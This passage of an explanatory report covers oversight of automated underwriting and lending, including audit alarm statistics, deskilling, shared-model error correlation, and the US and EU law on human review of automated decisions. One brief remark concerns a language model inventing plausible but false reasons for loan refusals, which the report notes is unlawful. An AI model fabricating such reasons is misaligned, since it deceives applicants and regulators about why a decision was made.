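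A good pilot doesn't justify ending the audits, because the people who apply in the third year may differ from those who applied in the first. The insurer should also keep random audits separate from targeted ones, such as checks on an agent whose customers never admit to smoking. Targeted audits find more errors per file, so including them in the total would make the software look worse than it is.

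### Upstart's automated loans

Some lenders have automated more of their decisions than life insurers have. Upstart's software assesses borrowers for banks and investors that fund the loans. In Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, the company gives the share of loans that it fully automated in the first half of 2026 as 91%. The definition has several limits:

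- For personal loans, it covers everything from the first request for a rate to the payment of the money. For car loans and home equity credit, it stops at approval, because local rules and other parties may require a person after that.
- It counts only human involvement that Upstart itself requires, so a car dealer or a bank may still have played a part.
- It covers loans, not applications. Fewer than one in five rate requests led to a loan, and the figure doesn't show how Upstart handled the rest.
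- Every loan counts equally. The average was about $7,800, so the share would probably be lower if Upstart measured it by money lent.

Home loans are much less automated. Upstart's chief executive, Paul Gu, said on the *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that "more than one quarter" of the company's home loans were fully automated. Upstart had made full automation of these loans possible only in June 2025, as PYMNTS reports in *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, and it then had to automate more of the checks on properties and on existing claims against them. In August 2026 Gu still thought automation was well below its potential, especially for loans backed by a car or a home, according to StockStory's *The 5 Most Interesting Analyst Questions From Upstart's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026).

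The filing also shows that a lender can learn about its mistakes late. Upstart groups its personal loans by the quarter they began. Of the twelve groups from spring 2023 to early 2026, it expects five to earn investors less than their target, including all four from the first year. It expects the twelve together to roughly meet their blended target of 10.8% a year. These are Upstart's own forecasts, and the newest groups have hardly any repayment history. They can't show whether human underwriters would have done better, since Upstart has no comparable group of loans approved by people.

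### Working out an alarm

An organisation needs to decide in advance how many errors should make it act. Suppose an insurer issues 2,000 accelerated policies a month and audits 200 of them. It counts an error when it should have refused the applicant or charged far more. The normal error rate is 2%, or four errors a month in the audits, and the insurer decides to act if it finds nine in a month.

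The table compares this with an alarm that adds up three months of audits and goes off at 20 errors.

| True error rate | Chance of alarm: 9 errors in 200 audits | Chance of alarm: 20 errors in 600 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 2% | 2% |
| 3% | 15% | 35% |
| 4% | 41% | 82% |
| 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If the error rate doubles, the monthly alarm will more likely than not miss it in the first month. Over three months, though, the monthly alarm is checked three times and has a 79% chance of detecting the increase at least once, only slightly below the three-month alarm's 82%.

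The main advantage of pooling is fewer false alarms. When the error rate is normal, the monthly alarm goes off by mistake about once in four years, and the three-month alarm about once in twelve. An insurer willing to accept as many false alarms as the monthly alarm produces could set the three-month alarm at 18 errors and catch a doubling of the error rate more than 90% of the time.

The disadvantage is delay. At 2,000 policies a month, a doubled error rate adds 40 bad policies every month, and doctors' statements may take weeks to arrive. If a data feed breaks and the error rate jumps to 10%, the insurer shouldn't have to wait until the end of the quarter to find out. It makes sense to run both alarms, one for sudden failures and one for gradual decline, and accept a few more false alarms.

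Neither alarm detects errors that the audits can't find. An insurer that relies on doctors' statements could miss a large increase in undisclosed smoking, and a lender that audits only approved loans won't notice if its software starts rejecting good borrowers.

### When people take decisions back

An alarm is useful only if the organisation has agreed what to do when it goes off. The rules below are for an invented insurer that fast-tracks applicants up to age 50.

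| Event | What goes back to underwriters | When the software resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: far fewer applicants than usual admit to smoking | Applicants from the agents or websites where the change occurred | When blood tests show that the answers are honest |
| Policy change: the age limit rises to 60 | Everyone aged 51 to 60 | When audits of that age group are good enough |
| Failed audit: the alarm goes off | The type of case with the errors, or every case if the cause is unknown | When the insurer has fixed the cause and a new sample confirms it |

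An insurer can notice drift before it finds any errors, because it sees applicants' answers long before audit results. Pickett and Holt suggest watching for an agent who suddenly sells many policies at the largest amount that qualifies for acceleration, and for a rise in applicants withdrawing when they learn they need a test. Either is a reason to investigate, though it could have an innocent explanation.

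Some software adjusts to drift by itself. In late 2025 Upstart's models responded to economic data by approving fewer people and charging more, according to Barchart's *5 insightful analyst questions from Upstart's Q3 earnings call*. In June 2026 Upstart estimated that the economy was making its unsecured personal loans about 50% riskier than in its baseline period. Automatic tightening can protect a lender faster than a committee could, but the same software makes this decision too, and it may overreact and refuse good borrowers. When it makes a large automatic change, a person should therefore check who is being refused.

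A policy change is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong. But if the insurer has never used accelerated underwriting for anyone over 50, its audits contain no evidence about that age group, and the Munich Re data suggest that errors cost more at older ages.

A better month after a failed audit doesn't prove that the problem has gone. If the error rate has risen to 3%, the audits will find six errors in an average month. A month with nine errors will probably be followed by one with fewer, even if nobody fixes anything. The insurer should need as much evidence to restart the software as it did to launch it.

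A named person who doesn't depend on sales should have the power to stop the software, because agents dislike delays and will want it switched back on. Stopping it doesn't correct policies that have already started. An insurer may be able to cancel a policy if the customer lied, but it generally has to honour one that its software underpriced from truthful answers.

### Whether enough skilled staff remain

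Audits depend on the skill that automation tends to erode. Seeman and Herzog say that an experienced underwriter should judge each audited case as carefully as a new application. If the auditors start missing errors, the audits will no longer give warning of them.

Life insurers are better placed than many lenders here, because they still fully underwrite applicants who don't qualify for acceleration. A lender in Upstart's position may have staff who check identities and payslips every day but rarely judge whether an applicant is a good risk. A shortage of underwriters may have hampered US car lenders during the pandemic.

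Suppose an underwriter can fully assess 200 files a month. The insurer with 2,000 accelerated policies would need ten more underwriters to assess them all itself, but its 200 monthly audits occupy only one. Giving all the audits to one specialist would be efficient, but nobody else would get practice on such cases. If ten underwriters who mostly handle other applications each do 20 audits a month, they stay familiar with accelerated cases, though they would still have to set aside their other work in an emergency.

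An insurer could test whether its underwriters are losing skill by planting a few old files with known errors among the audits each year. If underwriters found 90% of the serious problems before automation and find 70% three years later, the insurer should put more applications through full underwriting, even if the software's record looks excellent. Recruits should take the same test, since they may have learned the job after the software took over the routine cases.

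### When many firms use the same model

A firm can't tell from its own audits whether the people it wrongly rejects can find a loan or a job elsewhere. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of borrowers who would repay. If one of these borrowers applies to all three, the chance of being refused everywhere depends on whether the lenders make the same mistakes.

| Refused by all three | Unrelated decisions | Same model |
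|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0.1% | 10% |
| Would default | 51% | 80% |

With a shared model, one good borrower in ten can't get a loan anywhere, compared with one in a thousand if the lenders' decisions are unrelated. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference. But lenders also have a reason to like the shared model, because if their decisions are unrelated, almost half of the people who will default eventually get a loan (second row).

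*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation, and suggests that it can increase even when firms share only components, such as training data. Firms often share because few can afford to build their own software. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. They may not have used the same model, since a vendor can train a separate one for each client.

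*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared model excludes more people from work. Suppose three employers each hire ten people from the same ranked list. The first takes the top ten, so the person ranked eleventh is rejected there but is first in line at the second. Thirty people get jobs whether or not the employers share a ranking, although sharing one may change which thirty. A shared ranking that undervalues one social group could still concentrate the rejections in that group.

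This defence works only if the number of places is fixed. Refusing a good borrower doesn't free up a loan for somebody else, so in lending a shared mistake can reduce the number of good borrowers who get any credit. The defence also fails in hiring if each employer automatically rejects everyone who scores below, say, 70. Every employer then rejects a person who scores 69, however many jobs remain unfilled.

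Employers can lose too, because they end up competing for the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models a market in which every firm sees the same score for each applicant. For example, if ten firms can each interview one person and all choose the top candidate, who has a 90% chance of passing, they hire an average of 0.9 people in total. If they interview ten different candidates with an 80% chance each, they hire an average of eight. A firm might therefore do better by skipping some strong candidates. But Baek and colleagues found that firms would struggle to learn from their own records which candidates their rivals were pursuing, so the hiring platform would have to tell them.

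Another theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. But the limit holds only under the paper's assumptions, and even a small total loss can fall heavily on some people.

There is less evidence from real decisions. The pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues found more repeated rejections than a hypothetical baseline of independent decisions would produce. For someone who applied to firms X, Y and Z, the baseline was how often three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected. This ignores differences in ability, and even perfect software would reject weak applicants repeatedly. Very few people in the data applied to different employers that used exactly the same model, so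 the study mostly measures the effect of related models from one vendor. Using an identical model could well have a larger effect.

Using a different vendor may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. As employers and lenders switch to more accurate models, each may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may fall on the same people. A lender can look for signs of this by running its refused applications through a second model, but if both models refuse the same person, the refusal may be correct or may be an error they share.

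A lender's appeals process matters more if other lenders' models may make the same errors, because the applicant may be unable to borrow elsewhere. An officer who hears an appeal should ask for facts that weren't in the original file, such as rent receipts or an explanation for a missed payment. Another model could easily repeat the mistake if it were given the same file.

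## What the law accepts as a human decision

In some places, applicants have a legal right to ask a person to reconsider an automated refusal. They may also be entitled to reasons, or to a notice that the firm uses software, and for a few decisions the law doesn't let software refuse anyone. Many of these duties depend on whether a person really made the decision, and laws differ on how to tell. This section describes the law as of early December 2026.

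### Did a person decide?

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 when an officer clicks to confirm it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". An officer who approves three hundred files an hour would probably fail that test. Article 22 applies to each decision, so an officer's careful review of the difficult files passed on as exceptions doesn't make the software's routine refusals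 human decisions.

Under EU law, a score can itself be an automated decision, even if another company acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a score to a lender that refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided a number. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

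The Court set no percentage threshold for "draws strongly". A lender whose officers rarely depart from a credit bureau's score would need records showing that the officers weighed other information. A lender that often approves people with poor scores is safer.

In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that no person reviewed, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an account of the case by the French regulator, CNIL. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them for low customer ratings. The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" and considered the effect significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money on the platform.

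The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has appealed. The case can't show how much review would have been enough, but the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance gives an indication, since it would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to do so when warranted.

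California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions that apply from 1 January 2027, but they treat the recommendation stage very differently. California's rules, made under its consumer privacy law, cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, software falls outside them if a reviewer meets three conditions:

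- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers software that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes that decision. Software meets this test if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law covers hiring, lending and insurance, among other fields, although most insurers follow separate rules. A recruiter could meet all three of California's conditions and still be using software that Colorado regulates.

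### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that make it easier to show that software influenced a decision. If software scores, ranks or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them, and the employer looks at the output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the result (adopted text quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). The employer can rebut this with evidence.

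In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

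The table lists the kinds of evidence in the rules, with suggestions for how an employer might record each one.

| Evidence about the decision | Possible record |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information besides the software's output | Notes on the work samples and interview |
| The decision-maker had enough time | Time spent on each file, and the number of files per day |
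| The decision-maker had authority to conduct an independent review | A written policy, and past overrides that took effect |
| The decision-maker had expertise in the subject | Training and experience |
| The employer made a decision that differed from the output | The override log |

Recording a recruiter's judgment before the score appears would provide much better evidence of independent thinking than a policy saying it happens. But if the recruiter then changes the decision to match the score, the record will show that the software influenced it.

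The last kind of evidence could lead employers to pressure recruiters to override correct recommendations. None of these tests shows that human review improves decisions, and the experiments described earlier suggest that it often doesn't.

Software that only organises or summarises information for a human reviewer generally falls outside Colorado's law. A language model that condenses a résumé to one page would probably be exempt, but one that adds "strong match" at the top is making a recommendation.

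Rebutting the presumption means the law's requirements don't apply to the software for that decision. It doesn't show that the employer treated applicants fairly, and ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### What is the applicant owed?

US lenders have had to explain refusals to applicants since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't reach its minimum score, though "income too low for the amount requested" may be specific enough. If the lender relied on a credit score from a bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant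 to the score, the main factors that lowered it and the bureau's name.

The reasons a lender gives for refusing someone must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, so it can't ask a language model to make up plausible ones. "Other", which one model tested by Agarwal and colleagues often gave as a reason, wouldn't be specific enough. A lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't find out why the model refuses them.

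Colorado requires a notice before a firm uses covered software in a decision. A prominent public notice near the place where people apply is enough. More duties follow if the decision goes against the applicant. Suppose an employer using covered software rejects a woman on 1 February 2027:

1. By 3 March, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played, and tell her about her rights.
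2. On 10 March, she asks for more information about the software and for a person to review the decision. The employer has 15 days, until 25 March, to provide the information.
3. It must confirm the request for review within 10 days, by 20 March.
4. It must finish the review within 45 days, by 24 April.

Nearly twelve weeks could pass between the rejection and the end of the review, and somebody else may well have the job by then.

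This review must meet a different standard from the one for rebutting the presumption. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the power to change the decision. They must look at relevant primary evidence, such as the original application, and not default to the software's output. They also need enough information to understand the software's purpose, limitations and main factors. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review under the adopted rules.

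Employers need staff to handle requests for human review. If an employer uses covered software to reject 20,000 people a year and 3% of them ask for a review, the 600 reviews would take 300 hours at half an hour each. The law requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives employers some room to refuse requests, but they would be unwise to assume that ordinary staffing costs are a sufficient excuse.

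Applicants can also ask to correct wrong facts, such as a mistaken employment date, but not opinions, predictions or scores. A lender can send just one notice if its federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Firms must keep compliance records for at least three years.

In California, the notice comes earlier and contains more detail. Before or when a business collects the data, it must explain how the software works, what its output is used for and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, applicants can ask how the software processed their information and what it produced. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, whereas Colorado's law has no minimum size. California's privacy law also generally exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what banks collect for personal loans.

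Under the GDPR, a firm that makes solely automated decisions must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. If the firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must submit that part to the authority or court, which decides what the applicant can see. Three months later, Rijo reports, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

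### May software make the decision at all?

European data protection authorities interpret Article 22 as a ban with three exceptions. A firm may automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

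Automation has to be more than cheaper to count as "necessary". The authorities' guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. An employer with sixty applicants would have a much weaker case. Consent is also a doubtful basis in hiring, because applicants may feel they have no real choice.

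In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rules to let firms rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, the proposal would have changed the analysis in the Uber case if it had been law at the time.

The UK has already relaxed its version. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most significant automated decisions if the firm provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. A UK lender can therefore let software refuse the baker's loan without first showing that automation is necessary. The lender must tell her about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Employing an officer who routinely accepts the software's answer wouldn't free the lender from these duties, because the UK, too, treats a decision as automated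 unless a human was meaningfully involved.

The EU's AI Act doesn't ban automated decisions in hiring or lending either. It requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who have the training and authority to override or stop the software and who know about automation bias. Firms must also tell applicants when they use such a system and, for many significant decisions, explain its role on request. Firms that comply with the Act are still bound by the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

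These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and early in 2026 the European Parliament and national governments each supported 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A firm should check that the amendment is in force before relying on the later date.

California allows automated decisions but generally requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, a business doesn't have to offer either if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants this exception therefore has a legal reason to collect evidence that its software is accurate.

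Firing someone may call for a different rule. California's Senate Bill 947, as introduced in 2026, would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 has no general ban on automated decisions and no right to opt out in advance. A lender in Colorado can make automated decisions by default if it gives the required notices and offers human review after a refusal.

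### Health coverage and other insurance

Some US states don't let software make the final decision to deny medical care. Under a California law in force since 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional can deny, delay or change treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers may use software to help, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials personally and use independent medical judgment.

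These laws still allow insurers to automate approvals. For denials, they protect patients only if the doctor actually reviews the case, rather than signing with hardly any review, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. State insurance law generally doesn't cover health plans that large employers fund themselves, which are governed by federal law.

Rules for other kinds of insurance mostly concern how the insurer manages its software. In its 2023 model bulletin, which many states have adopted, the NAIC tells insurers to have a written programme for governing and testing AI, including systems bought from vendors. It also reminds them that existing insurance law applies however they make a decision.

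Colorado goes further for insurers that use outside consumer data, or algorithms and models based on it. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) describes how the state extended its rules for life insurers to health and car insurers. Senior managers must oversee the models, with clear responsibility for them. Insurers had to comply and submit a report by 1 July 2026, and must report every year after that, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance expands AI related governance and risk management obligations*.

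An insurer subject to Colorado's insurance algorithm law counts as complying with Senate Bill 26-189 when it sells policies, sets prices or handles claims. Health insurers also have their own exemption. Neither exemption covers hiring, so an insurer that uses software to score both customers and job applicants may have to give only the applicants the notices and human reviews that Senate Bill 26-189 requires.

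### Is Colorado's law in force?

Senate Bill 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The attorney general adopted the accompanying rules on 19 November 2026, but Staney described them on 3 December as not yet final.

It is less clear whether the state can enforce the new law. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in federal court. Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also describes enforcement as suspended. But KPA, in *Colorado workplace compliance news resources*, dates the order to 27 April, before the new law existed, and says the order blocked the earlier law. KPA thinks replacing the earlier law ended the lawsuit's immediate practical effect.

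An employer that postponed its preparations because of the order would be taking a risk. It can't later recreate a recruiter's reasons for a decision made in January, and those reasons may be its only evidence against the presumption.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a firm generally gets 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers fixable, though it may not get that time if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. In those cases, fault is divided between the software's developer and the firm using it, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

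### Objections from both sides

Business groups object to the timetable and breadth of the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies need at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had said enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this statement isn't binding. The Chamber also wants a narrower presumption and a published estimate of the cost.

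The complaint about timing is reasonable because firms had only six weeks between the adoption of the rules and the law's start date to redesign notices, train reviewers and begin keeping records. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the October hearing, technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws.

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's and that the rules should raise it. Firms operating in both states do face extra work, but California's higher threshold excludes many cases in which a recruiter reads the file and still follows a biased recommendation. Colorado at least gives those applicants notice and a chance to request another review.

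Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. The law could leave applicants with little protection. They can't sue under it, and a firm may decline a human review that it considers commercially unreasonable. An applicant who never learns that the firm rebutted the presumption may also have no practical way to challenge its evidence.

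### Requirements at each stage

The table summarises the main duties. The entries for the exception stage cover the files that software decides. Officers' decisions on the remaining files follow the rules in the first column.

| | Recommendation stage | Exception stage | Default stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | No restriction if human review is meaningful, but a bureau's score can count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it | Needs a contract, legal authority or explicit consent, plus safeguards | Same conditions for every significant decision |
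| EU: AI Act, once high-risk duties apply | Trained overseers who can override the software; notices and, often, explanations | Same | Same |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | Automated decision rules don't apply if human involvement is meaningful | Allowed with information, human intervention and a chance to contest; stricter for sensitive data | Same |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Not covered if the reviewer meets all three conditions | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Same |
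| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Covered if the software materially influences the decision; presumed if the reviewer sees a score | Notice; after a refusal, an explanation, correction of facts and human review where commercially reasonable | Same |
| US credit law | Specific, accurate reasons for refusal | Same | Same |
| California health coverage law | A qualified professional decides whether care is medically necessary | Software may approve, but a professional must make medical denials | Not allowed for medical denials |
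| Colorado insurance rules | Governance of models and annual reports | Same | Same |
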